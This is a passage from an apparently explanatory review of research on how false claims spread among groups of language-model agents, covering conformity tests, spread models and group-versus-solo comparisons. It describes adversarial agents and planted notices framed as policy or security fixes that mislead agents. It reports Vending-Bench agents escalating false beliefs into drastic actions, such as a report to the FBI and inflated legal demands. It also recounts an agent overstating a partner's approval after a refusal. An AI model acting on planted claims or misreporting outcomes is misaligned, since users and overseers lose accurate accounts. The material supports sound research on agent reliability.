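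| Model | Alone | Group without roles | Group with roles | Group without roles, answering from notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6 | 36.0 | 41.6 | 13.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.5 | 28.7 | 45.9 | 24.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8 | 50.4 | 57.2 | 44.6 |
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 56.0 | 64.2 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30.2 | 63.3 | 57.8 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.5 | 68.9 | 74.8 | 57.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.6 | 70.3 | 99.7 | 88.0 |

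All 13 models did worse under group pressure, and most did worst against the group with roles. Knowing the subject gave limited protection. Working alone, the models got only 9% of general-knowledge questions wrong, but a group without roles overturned 48% of their correct answers. Larger models weren't reliably more resistant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much harder to mislead than the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the largest Qwen3 model was slightly easier to mislead than the smallest.

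Writing notes helped some models and harmed others. GPT-5 lost 27% of its correct answers during the conversation but only 3% when it answered from its notes. Llama 3.1 8B lost 62% during the conversation and 85% when it answered from its notes. The paper also gives figures for notes taken after group conversations with roles, but they are inconsistent. GPT-5 reportedly lost under 2% of its correct answers in that condition, yet its error rate rose from 17.6% to 39.3%, which is impossible if the questions were the same. The figures for several other models have the same problem, so those results are best left aside.

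The published examples still illustrate how a false claim can get into the notes. When asked how many tails humans have, a model that faced the group with roles answered "three" and wrote in its notes that "the collective expert testimony and embryological evidence strongly support this interpretation". The experts were agents instructed to push that answer, and they had made up the evidence. A model reading these notes in a later session would see only that several experts had agreed.

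In groups without roles, the effect grew with the number of agents and levelled off at about seven. In groups with roles, it peaked at six. In groups of nine or more, the models made fewer errors than they did alone, and the paper suggests that the size of the group made them suspicious. That may be right, but the make-up of the group changed along with its size. Most of the agents added to the largest groups only agreed, and they spoke last, so the models may have been reacting to the repetitive agreement.

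The study tried three remedies. In "cognitive anchoring", the model had to settle on its own answer first and treat everything the others said as an unverified claim. This cut the share of GPT-4o's correct answers that the group with roles overturned from 56% to 17%. "Source scrutiny", in which the model was asked to analyse how the group was trying to persuade it, cut the share to 25%. The third remedy was further training. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained only on examples of resisting a misleading group, the share of its correct answers that were overturned fell from 99% to 18%. But it had learned to dismiss everyone, and even when the group supported the correct answer, it now got 38.5% of the questions it had answered correctly alone wrong. When half the training examples showed a group that was right, the model gave up 21.5% of its correct answers with a misleading group and 1.1% with a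 correct one. The study reports that its defences reduced the effect by 74% on average.

These results only partly apply to the Village. The groups were trying to mislead, and they argued harder for a false answer than an honest colleague would. The models could also have learned the answers to the questions in training, and anchoring relies on that kind of knowledge. An agent that tried to anchor on what it knew about the contact list would have had only o3's claim.

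### Majority size and stated confidence

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after actors in the room had all given the same wrong answer. Many went along with the group. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, ran a version of this experiment with 23 open models. After a model had answered a question correctly alone, they told it that other models had chosen a particular wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that models dropped in favour of that wrong one.

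| What the model saw | Broad multiple choice (MMLU) | Hard science (GPQA) | Recall of facts (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| Wrong majority, one correct peer | 15.3 | 46.0 | 54.9 |
| Four wrong peers | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |
| Four wrong peers, sounding certain | 18.6 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| Four wrong peers, giving a short reason | 24.9 | 54.9 | 74.2 |

The first peer had the largest effect, and one correct peer helped noticeably. Groups were less persuasive on all three sets of questions when they sounded certain, and slightly more persuasive when they gave a short reason. *Herd Behavior* (2025), by contrast, had drawn on human research to propose that agents follow the group more when their peers seem confident and they are unsure themselves. Some of the answers that models abandoned were lucky guesses. But even among answers that a model had kept against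 one wrong peer, four peers overturned 15% on the broad questions and 34% on the science questions.

On the factual questions, models gave way most often when the answer was a number (77.5%) or a date (74.4%), and less often when it was a person's name (59.8%). Hussain and Nielbo attribute this to how little there is to check in a bare number. A claim that a list has 93 people on it is an example.

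Newer models conform as well. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to choose a word to complete a sentence, then told them that other participants had all picked a different word. When the model sometimes chose that word on its own, one other participant raised the word's share of the model's answers by 22 percentage points, and ten raised it by 49. Nearly all of the increase came with the first five participants. But when the group's word changed the meaning of the sentence, the models almost never adopted it.

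Several words could reasonably fill each blank, so a model that adopted the group's choice wasn't necessarily making a mistake. The more useful result is that the models would move only so far. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou conclude that a group could lead a model a long way from its own view through a series of small, plausible steps. Something similar seems to have happened with Heifer, as the claims went from "reviewed" to "validated" to "adopted", each only a little stronger than the last. If Sonnet 4.5 had announced straight after the refusal that Heifer was deploying the tool worldwide, Opus 4.1 might well have objected.

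Better models seem to resist more, but it is unclear whether this is because of their size or their accuracy. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that larger models conformed less when they could reason before answering, but these models were also more accurate. Hussain and Nielbo found that accuracy on the broad questions predicted resistance and that size had no effect.

Hussain and Nielbo tested five ways of prompting a model to resist pressure from its peers while answering immediately. Each one that worked also made the model less likely to accept a correct answer from its peers, a problem also seen in the Llama model that learned to dismiss everyone. On the broad questions, the most effective published method reduced the loss of correct answers by 7.9 percentage points but also reduced useful corrections by 15.3 points. Asking the model to work through the problem before answering improved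 both figures, but only in subjects where it could reliably derive the answer. On the recall questions, reasoning involved the same trade-off as the other methods.

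## A mathematical model of how a false claim spreads

The conformity experiments measured how a model responds to its peers in a single exchange. When agents work together over several rounds, an agent that gives in to its peers in one round adds to the pressure on the others in the next. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this process with equations much like those for the spread of a disease. The equations show how a claim can spread through a group even if each agent would probably reject it the first time.

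### Adoption and false consensus

The model follows a single false claim that is small enough to check on its own, such as "the budget meeting is on Tuesday at ten". The claim may contradict the facts, or an agent may attribute it to a message or document that doesn't support it.

An agent can adopt the claim, or use it as a premise, by stating it outright. It can also do so silently, for instance by sending out the budget without Birch's figures and never mentioning a meeting.

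In the model, sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim by round t. The average of these probabilities over the group is the coverage, S(t). The group has reached a false consensus when S(t) rises above a chosen threshold and stays there for a chosen number of consecutive rounds, so a brief spike does not count. Xie and colleagues do not set either number. A threshold of one half would match the everyday idea that most of the group believes the claim.

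### The update rule

The communication graph is a map of who reads whom. It has a link from agent j to agent i if j's output goes into i's context, and j is then one of i's neighbours. Two numbers describe the agents:

- β is the chance that one neighbour who has adopted the claim gets an agent to adopt it in a given round;
- δ is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round, whether by forgetting it, correcting itself or checking it.

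The probability for the next round is then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) · sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) · fᵢ(t)

The first term covers an agent that already held the claim and keeps it. The second covers an agent that didn't hold it and is now persuaded, which happens with probability

fᵢ(t) = 1 − ∏ (1 − β · sⱼ(t)), multiplied over all neighbours j

Each neighbour makes one independent attempt per round to persuade the agent. Neighbour j succeeds with probability β · sⱼ(t), so the product is the probability that they all fail. With β = 0.37, one believing neighbour persuades the agent 37% of the time, and three do so 75% of the time, since 1 − 0.63³ ≈ 0.75.

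### Four agents and one believer

Suppose four agents all read one another, β is 0.37 and δ is 0.025. One agent believes the claim at the start, so coverage is 25%.

In the first round, the believer keeps the claim with probability 0.975. Each of the other three agents has one believing neighbour and adopts the claim with probability 0.37. Coverage is now (0.975 + 3 × 0.37) / 4, or about 52%.

In the second round, the three newcomers also influence one another. Each has a 0.63 chance of not having adopted the claim yet. If it hasn't, the original believer and the two other newcomers persuade it with probability 1 − (1 − 0.37 × 0.975)(1 − 0.37 × 0.37)², or 0.52. Including the chance that it adopted the claim earlier and kept it, each newcomer has a 0.69 chance of holding the claim after this round, and coverage reaches 76%.

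| Round | First believer | Each of the other three | Coverage | A believer with no neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| 1 | 97.5% | 37% | 52% | 97.5% |
| 2 | 96.0% | 69% | 76% | 95.1% |
| 3 | 95.9% | 87% | 89% | 92.7% |

If the rounds continue, coverage levels off at about 97%. A believer with no neighbours can only drop the claim, and there is an even chance that it has done so after about 27 rounds. In the group, an agent that drops the claim usually gets it back from the others.

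### When a claim grows

At the start, hardly anyone has adopted the claim, so the equations simplify. Nearly every agent is still open to persuasion, and the chance of being persuaded is close to β times the sum of the neighbours' probabilities. If A is a table with a 1 for every link and a 0 everywhere else, and I is the identity matrix, the whole group follows

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] · s(t)

Repeating this step multiplies the claim's presence by roughly 1 − δ + βρ(A) each round. The claim grows if that factor is above 1, which means

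βρ(A) > δ

ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the table, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If every agent forwards every message it receives to all the agents that read its messages, the number of copies grows in the long run by an average factor of ρ(A) per round. With four fully connected agents, each copy becomes three in the next round, so ρ(A) is 3. In a star with a central agent and four workers, one copy at the centre becomes four, and each worker then sends its copy back only to the centre. The number of copies quadruples every two rounds, so ρ(A) is 2. In a one-way chain, the last agent has no one to forward messages to, so the copying stops and ρ(A) is 0.

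In the example, βρ(A) is 1.11, far above the δ of 0.025. At that δ, β would have to fall below about 0.008 to stop the number of believers from growing. Faster forgetting alone wouldn't be enough, because even if every agent dropped the claim after one round (δ = 1), the first believer would persuade 1.11 others on average before dropping it.

The condition misses an important case. Xie and colleagues tested a one-way chain of five agents, for which ρ(A) is 0 and the condition predicts no growth. The text they planted still reached 92% of the agents, because it only had to pass down the chain once and the agents hardly ever dropped it. The condition therefore indicates whether a claim can keep itself going by circulating, but a claim that can't may still take much longer to fade than a pipeline takes to finish its work. Xie and colleagues call the condition a heuristic and warn against treating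 it as a calibrated measure of risk.

### Memory files

An agent that rereads its own notes is in effect its own neighbour. The model does not include this case because its graphs have no links from an agent to itself.

Suppose such a link is added for a believer with no neighbours, and reading its own note persuades it as often as a colleague would, with β = 0.37. The probability that it believes the claim then settles at 1 − δ/β, or about 93%, instead of falling towards zero. A single agent with a false note could keep believing a claim indefinitely and pass it on whenever it met a colleague. This is a crude way to represent memory, because a note doesn't change when its author has doubts, and an agent may delete the note. But it fits the four-day search for the contact list better than a model in which agents gradually forget.

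### Fitted values

To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword and recorded which agents' outputs contained it in each of five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each network shape and chose the values that best fit the average curve.

| Network shape | β | δ | Coverage at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star (everything goes through a central agent) | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
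| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Fully connected | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The example above used the values for the fully connected group, which is the shape closest to the Village's shared chat.

The close fits are weaker evidence than they look, because a good fit is not surprising with two adjustable numbers and only five points on the curve. The agents were also copying a meaningless string, which isn't adoption by the paper's definition. An agent has no reason to doubt a codeword, so the tiny values of δ are poor evidence of how often agents correct a false claim.

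Xie and colleagues also fitted the model to logs in which agents had received false instructions as part of real tasks. The predicted curves were typically off by about 17 percentage points for these logs, compared with 3 to 7 for the codeword. The estimates of β ranged from 0.22 to 0.985.

### Six frameworks and a planted notice

The main experiment used six software frameworks for connecting agents. LangChain and MetaGPT arranged the agents in a chain, LangGraph and CrewAI in a star, and AutoGen and CAMEL in a fully connected group. Each setup had three or four agents, including one that reviewed the others' work. The researchers put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions.

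In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end; in the sixth, LangChain, adoption averaged 89%. The reviewers didn't reliably stop it, which is a poor sign for teams that rely on a final check. However, the first agent's instructions contained the notice, so only the later agents' behaviour is evidence of spread.

A second experiment put false claims into ordinary messages and checked whether they affected the finished work. A bare claim rarely did, except in one set of MetaGPT tasks, where it affected the work in 47% of runs. When the message presented the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, it affected the work in 77% to 100% of runs in every framework except CrewAI, where the figure was between 32% and 52%. So β depends heavily on wording, which a single value for a group does not show. The results also suggest that many stray errors have no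 effect. An agent's false claim is more dangerous if it looks like an instruction, as o3's request to look up the contact list did.

### Central agents

In the two star-shaped frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, the infection rate was 100% when the claim started with the central agent. When it started with a worker, the rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

The model predicts the direction of this difference but not its size. In a star of four agents, a claim that starts at the centre should have an early advantage of √3, or about 1.7, over one that starts with a worker. The measured ratios were 10.3 and 6.3. One likely reason is that the model uses the same β for every link. A worker may readily accept what its supervisor tells it, while the supervisor may take the worker's report less seriously or never pass it on, so false claims would spread more easily from the supervisor than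 from a worker.

### Late correction

Xie and colleagues argue that a false claim becomes harder to reverse as work accumulates on top of it, an effect they call consensus inertia. Correcting a wrong data source in the first round contradicts one sentence, but correcting it later also contradicts the design, code and tests that depend on it.

The argument is plausible, but the measurements don't test it. The researchers intervened at step 2, 4 or 6 and counted the rounds of false material that had built up by then, which came to 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 respectively. That count would rise with time even if every late correction worked perfectly. The equations don't include inertia either, because δ stays the same however long an agent has held the claim. A proper test would measure how often a correction succeeds at each step.

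### Independent attempts and extra links

The assumption that neighbours make independent attempts is doubtful, because it implies that a copied claim influences an agent as much as a separate report does. If that were true, agents would always double count copied evidence.

Hussain and Nielbo's figures provide a rough check of the formula. If four wrong peers each made an independent attempt at the rate measured for one peer, they would overturn 89% of correct answers on the factual questions and 84% on the hard science questions. They actually overturned 71% and 55%. Part of the gap arises because the averages combine models that change their answers easily with models that do so less easily, but additional peers probably also have less effect than the formula implies. This could be why the fitted β was so much lower in the fully connected group, where each agent had four neighbours repeating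 the same claim.

Adding links can also reduce the influence each link carries. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, use a more detailed model in which an agent may have heard a claim without repeating it, or may have rejected it and kept the evidence against it. They prove that the effect of adding links depends on whether a sender's influence is divided among its readers. If every reader gets the full message, as in a group chat, a claim grows faster in a better-connected network. If a sender has a fixed amount of influence to divide among its readers, and the agents are equally susceptible, the number of links doesn't affect whether a new claim starts to grow.

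The test of the first case used six copies of Grok 4.3. The average number of neighbours that immediately accepted a planted claim rose from 0.67 when each agent had two neighbours to 1.67 when each had five. One third of exposed neighbours accepted the claim in every network, but the design fixed that share in advance. Each agent saw one reliability score for its own source and another for its neighbour's report, and the neighbour's score was higher for two of the six agents. The model followed the scores in all 420 decisions. The experiment confirms that extra links expose more agents, but it can't show how readily agents accept false claims without such scores.

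### One claim at a time

All of these experiments began with a planted claim, and the model likewise starts after someone has already adopted one.

The model also treats the claim as fixed, but the Heifer claim grew stronger as agents passed it on. Each version would need a separate run, and the model can't represent one version turning into the next. It can describe how a belief spreads to more agents, but not the exaggeration that made the Heifer claim so harmful.

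### Error rates instead of single claims

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tracks the share of each agent's claims that are false. The chance that one agent adopts a claim from another is

P = σ(β₁c − β₂D + β₃S)

Here c is the speaker's confidence, D measures how much the two agents disagree, and S reflects the speaker's position in the network. The three β values are weights, and the function σ turns the weighted sum into a probability. To get the next round's error rates, the model multiplies the agents' current rates by a matrix of influences based on these probabilities, then adds a term for new errors. Without new errors, the rates shrink if the matrix's spectral radius is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

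This model, unlike Xie's, allows agents to make new mistakes. It also assumes that confident claims spread more easily, but Hussain and Nielbo found that groups were less persuasive when they sounded certain.

Jamshidi tested six agents on 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. The agents were built on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. Without interference, the share of false claims stayed at about 0.6%. When one compromised agent inserted false claims, the share rose from 8.2% to 14.6%. When the component that checked claims was biased towards accepting false ones, the share rose from 8.9% to 16.4%.

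The shape and size of the group mattered too. Under attack, 9.1% of claims were false when the agents were connected in a ring, 12.6% when they were fully connected and 13.9% when a few agents had most of the links. The rate was 9.4% in groups of three and 15.7% in groups of twelve. It also rose with longer discussions, from 8.2% after one round to 16.1% after ten.

The undisturbed runs are the most informative because they show that discussion doesn't increase errors in every group. But these runs used public questions, on which models that know the answer can correct the others.

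The exact figures should be treated with caution because some of the tables conflict. One lists the false share in undisturbed runs as 1.8% instead of 0.6%. Another lists error growth with one compromised agent as a factor of 1.28, but a rise from 8.2% to 14.6% is a factor of 1.78. The threshold also didn't always predict whether errors would fade. With two compromised agents, Jamshidi estimated that each false claim produced 0.81 more, so errors should have faded, but their share rose from 7.1% to 11.2%.

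### Averaging opinions

Researchers also use an older kind of model, in which agents average their opinions. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) distinguishes models of yes-or-no opinions from models in which an opinion is a number on a scale. The best-known model of the second kind is DeGroot's, from 1974. Each agent's new opinion is a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' current opinions:

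xᵢ(t+1) = Σ wᵢⱼ · xⱼ(t), where each agent's weights add up to 1

If every agent can reach every other through the network and at least one agent gives some weight to its own opinion, they all end up with the same opinion. That opinion is a weighted average of their starting opinions, with more weight given to better-connected agents.

In DeGroot's model, if one believer starts at 1, three other agents start at 0 and all weights are equal, all four move to 0.25 and stay there. In Xie's model, the same group ends up at 97%. The results differ because an agent at 0 in DeGroot's model holds an opposing view and pulls the others towards it, whereas an agent without the claim in Xie's model has no influence, so nothing counteracts the believers' influence.

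Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, tested DeGroot's model on groups of 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents that discussed topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. The agents converged at about the speed the model predicts, but it correctly predicted whether an agent would end up for, neutral or against only 32% of the time, no better than chance. Groups tended to turn against Bitcoin and in favour of veganism, even when most agents had started on the other side.

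Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, found a similar pull in Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They had groups of 30 agents discuss climate change, vaccines and gun control, and added a term to the averaging model that draws every agent towards one fixed opinion. This cut the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. The weight on neighbours' opinions was often small, between 0.004 and 0.17, compared with 0.17 to 0.37 for the fixed opinion. In several cases, an opinion model with no term for neighbours predicted best. The fixed opinion may partly reflect the prompts or the method of scoring messages, so it isn't necessarily something the language models learned in training.

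Most shared false beliefs concern things about which a model has no earlier opinion. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that situation by asking groups of five agents about a fictional person, "What kind of person is Noah?" Averaging described DeepSeek V3's opinions almost perfectly over 20 rounds but fitted Mistral Large's poorly. Even the good fit needs careful interpretation, because once agents agree, any averaging rule correctly predicts that their opinions won't change.

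Agents can also do well when new evidence keeps arriving. Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues, in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, had groups of 12 and 23 agents work out which of three films a set of descriptions referred to. Unlike the agents looking for the contact list, each agent received a new private clue every round. It used the clue to update its probabilities, then combined them with its neighbours'. The agents closely followed the theoretical model and settled on the right film, *Pulp Fiction*, even when some clues were misleading.

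Averaging therefore suits opinions that come in degrees, such as how promising a tool is, and works best once it allows for the language model's own leanings. With fresh evidence added, it also suits questions that agents can investigate separately. Jamshidi's model is meant for the overall error rate of a group answering many questions. Xie's model better fits a yes-or-no claim about a private event, such as whether a meeting took place, because one colleague's word may be enough to convince an agent, and most agents have no evidence to weigh against it. None of these models fully describes what happened with Heifer. An average can never be more extreme than the most extreme starting opinion, and no agent initially believed that Heifer was using the tool.

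## Whether groups of agents do worse than a single agent

A false claim can reach every agent in a group within a few rounds, but this doesn't prove the group made matters worse. A single agent given the same job might have invented the same claim and acted on it for just as long. To find out, researchers need to compare the group with an agent working alone, ideally with the same information and computing budget.

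Groups might be expected to do worse for several reasons. Agents may count copies of one claim as independent support. If they run on similar models, they may make the same mistakes. Adding agents to a project may add places for an error to enter, and each agent may assume that another agent has checked the work. A claim is also harder to remove from ten memory files than from one. None of these reasons is conclusive, and an agent can also escalate a false belief alone.

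### A shopkeeper working alone

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put one model at a time in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee and ordered stock by email. It saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history but could save notes. It instructed a subordinate agent to fill the machine.

Most of the breakdowns began the same way. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that day the agent assumed the goods had arrived. It told the subordinate to stock the machine, and the subordinate reported an error because the goods weren't there yet. The agent only had to wait and check again.

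In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the system had failed. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, announced that the business was closed, and then noticed that a $2 fee was still leaving its account. It took this for theft and wrote to the FBI to report an "automated cyber financial crime". In a separate run, Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had kept its money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day, shortened its legal deadlines from 30 days to one second, and at one point demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50.

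Both beliefs grew more detailed and led to more drastic actions, much as the Heifer claim did, although no second agent shared them. Sonnet took its own announcement that the business had closed as confirmation, which made an ordinary fee look criminal. It could have used the subordinate's accurate error reports to correct itself, but it read them as further signs of failure.

These results come from five runs each of models from early 2025, so they are a poor guide to how often current agents break down. They do rule out the simple explanation that the agents got confused because their context was full. Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its context filled, and across models, when the context filled was barely related to when sales stopped.

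The basic argument for groups is that another agent has a different context and may not share the first agent's mistake. Gemini 2.0 Flash, working alone, declared that its business had failed and did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. It recovered by itself when it worked out from the date on a delivery email that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock them. A second agent that hadn't already concluded that the business had failed might have checked the email much sooner.

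### More agents, more errors?

Suppose three agents each do one part of a job, each has a 10% chance of making a mistake, and any mistake spoils the result. The job then fails 27% of the time, since 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) states more generally that if errors are independent, the failure rate of n agents is at most n times that of one agent.

But the rule compares the group with an agent that does only one part of the job. An agent that did all three parts alone would also have three chances to go wrong. Dividing the work adds errors only if it adds steps, such as handing over results, or loses information.

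A coordinator that checks the parts can more than offset the extra risk. If it catches 70% of the mistakes, each part has a 3% chance of spoiling the result, and the job fails about 9% of the time.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested different ways of organising agents on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. Single agents and groups had the same total token budget. The table shows average success rates and what the paper calls trace-level error amplification. The last column is calculated from the success rates.

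| Design | Success rate | Trace-level error amplification | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent agents, results joined at the end | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Agents that discuss with one another | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Coordinator plus some discussion | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

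The 17.2 factor is an estimate, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. It cannot mean that groups failed 17 times as often, because the single agents already failed 53% of the time. Kim and colleagues estimate that groups failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

The factor also doesn't measure shared beliefs. It is highest for the independent agents, which never communicated and so couldn't confirm one another's claims. Its meaning for them is unclear, since the paper lists their rate of coordination failures as 0%. The factor by itself didn't predict success once the researchers accounted for other features of the groups.

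The paper's counts of factual errors are more useful. Groups in which a coordinator or other agents checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent. Groups whose agents worked independently made 4.6% more. Checking helped most in financial analysis, where figures are relatively easy to compare.

The type of task mattered far more than the number of agents. In financial analysis, a coordinated group succeeded 63% of the time and a single agent 35%. One agent could read company filings while another followed the news, and the coordinator could compare what they found. In a planning game based on Minecraft, where each step depends on the previous one, the single agent succeeded 57% of the time and the groups between 17% and 35%. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the item in three turns, while a group split this between several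 agents and used up its budget on messages. The groups' lower scores came from this overhead rather than from a false belief.

Kim and colleagues also found that groups usually stopped helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. If that holds, better models will have less to gain from working in groups. But the finding rests on only six sets of tasks, and the office tasks were an exception. Single agents succeeded on 63% of those, and groups that discussed their work succeeded on 66%.

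### Passing a text along a chain

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that errors can shrink as agents pass a text along. The first agent in each chain wrote about one of ten subjects, such as photosynthesis, vaccines or the Roman Empire. The second received the original prompt and the first answer, then wrote its own version. In half the 500 chains, a third agent did the same with both earlier answers.

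The researchers split every answer into claims, compared the claims with verified facts and had a language model judge how well supported they were. This gave a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the third in the three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains.

Of the claims the researchers tracked from one agent to the next, the later agent corrected 35%, weakened 19%, repeated 21% without fixing the error and worsened 7%. It also deleted 11% and spoiled or needlessly removed another 4% that had been right. These losses help explain why factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, while the hallucination score improved, since an agent can lower its hallucination score by saying less.

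The size of the improvement is uncertain because the main experiment seems to have used the models in a fixed order. GPT-5.3's average score exactly matches the average for first agents, and Llama 3 70B's exactly matches the average for third agents. Some of the drop from 0.422 to 0.272 may therefore come from differences between the models rather than from correction.

A second test varied the order of the models, and the final scores ranged from 0.263 to 0.338, compared with 0.417 for a single agent. The two most informative chains, which ended with GPT-5.3, scored 0.326 and 0.338, well below the 0.418 that GPT-5.3 averaged when it wrote first. Their accuracy was about the same as a single agent's. Reading the other models' answers seems to have helped, but a model that revised its own answer also improved, to 0.371, so part of the benefit came from making a second attempt.

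All ten subjects are general knowledge, which agents can check against their training. An agent revising a text about o3's contact list would have nothing to compare it with. It might add a cautious phrase, or make the claim more convincing by writing it more clearly. The paper also describes a test with deliberately inserted errors but gives no results. For now, the finding is good evidence that chains of agents can correct errors about public facts, but very weak evidence that they can correct false beliefs about private events.

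### Details that disappear in discussion

A group can also lose the details it needs to catch a false claim. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) broke 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 news stories into short factual statements, and labelled a statement critical if it could change how someone judged the issue. Each agent received some of the statements and a starting opinion. After three rounds of discussion, between 22% and 72% of the critical statements were missing from the agents' messages, depending on the model, the topic and whose messages each agent could read. GPT-4.1 lost the most, while Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 lost between 22% and 38%.

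Agents also drop facts without any discussion, because they shorten what they have already written. The researchers had GPT-4.1 agents write about the news stories for three rounds without seeing one another's messages. These agents lost 19% of the critical facts, compared with 68% when every agent read all the others' messages, so discussion caused most of the loss.

A fact counted as lost when no agent stated it any more, so it could still have been in an agent's context. This possibility matters less if the agents then write summaries for their next session, since they are likely to leave out a fact that nobody has mentioned for a while. The surviving facts also tended to be more general than the lost ones. For a claim such as "Heifer validated our tool", the details most likely to be lost would be the wording of the reply and who received it.

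The paper also tested whether a group would notice a planted falsehood. One agent received a false claim about a news story, while the others received true facts from the article. GPT-4.1 recognised every false claim when it had the whole article, but 59% of the groups' final outputs contained the false claim. Of the groups that picked it up early, only about 13% had dropped it by the end.

This result comes closer to a shared false belief than the experiment with ten general subjects, because the agents needed facts from a particular article. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the single model had the complete article, while each agent in the group had only part of it and one agent was promoting the falsehood. The paper's finding that groups reached the wrong verdict in 19% of clear-cut moral cases has a similar problem. The researchers chose cases that a single model got right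 when given all the facts, so the groups could at best match it.

### Facts that only one agent knows

Since the 1980s, psychologists have used puzzles called hidden profiles to study groups whose members have different information. Group members all know certain facts, which point to the wrong answer. Each person also knows a fact that the others don't, and these facts together point to the right answer. Nobody knows which facts the others lack.

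In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) created 65 such puzzles for agents. In one, four agents must choose between West City, East Town and North Hill. They all know that West City has well-supplied hotels, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the answer is North Hill.

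Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30% of the time, while single agents that had all the facts did so 81% of the time. The single agents knew more than any group member did, so this gap isn't by itself good evidence against groups. Before discussion, the agents in the groups were right 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model. Discussion improved accuracy for nearly all the models, but by much less than it could have.

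The agents' main problem was not sharing what they knew. When every agent had to post all its facts in the first round, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 of the puzzles rose from 4% to 93%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17% to 98%. A less drastic rule raised GPT-4.1 to 80% and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 73%. It required each agent to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then list the strongest evidence and remaining doubts before voting.

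Human groups have the same difficulty. On three of the puzzles, discussion raised their accuracy from 13% to 39%, but people who had all the facts were right 60% of the time. A 2012 review of many such studies, cited in *Consilience* (2026), found that groups spend more time on facts every member knows than on facts only one member has.

Larger groups of agents gained less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. Each group size had different puzzles, and most had only five to seven, so the trend is tentative. Telling one agent to disagree raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

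Shared false beliefs often have the structure of a hidden profile. In the budget example, Birch was the only agent that could have reported having no note of the meeting, and it apologised instead. In the Village, Claude Opus 4.1 had received an explicit refusal from Heifer, while the other agents were relying on Sonnet 4.5's claim. The group as a whole had better evidence than most of its members but didn't use it. A lone agent with Opus 4.1's inbox would have had less reason to believe that Heifer approved of the tool.

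### Similar models

A second opinion is useful only if the second agent would not have made the same mistake. If two agents are each wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong 1% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when they always make the same errors.

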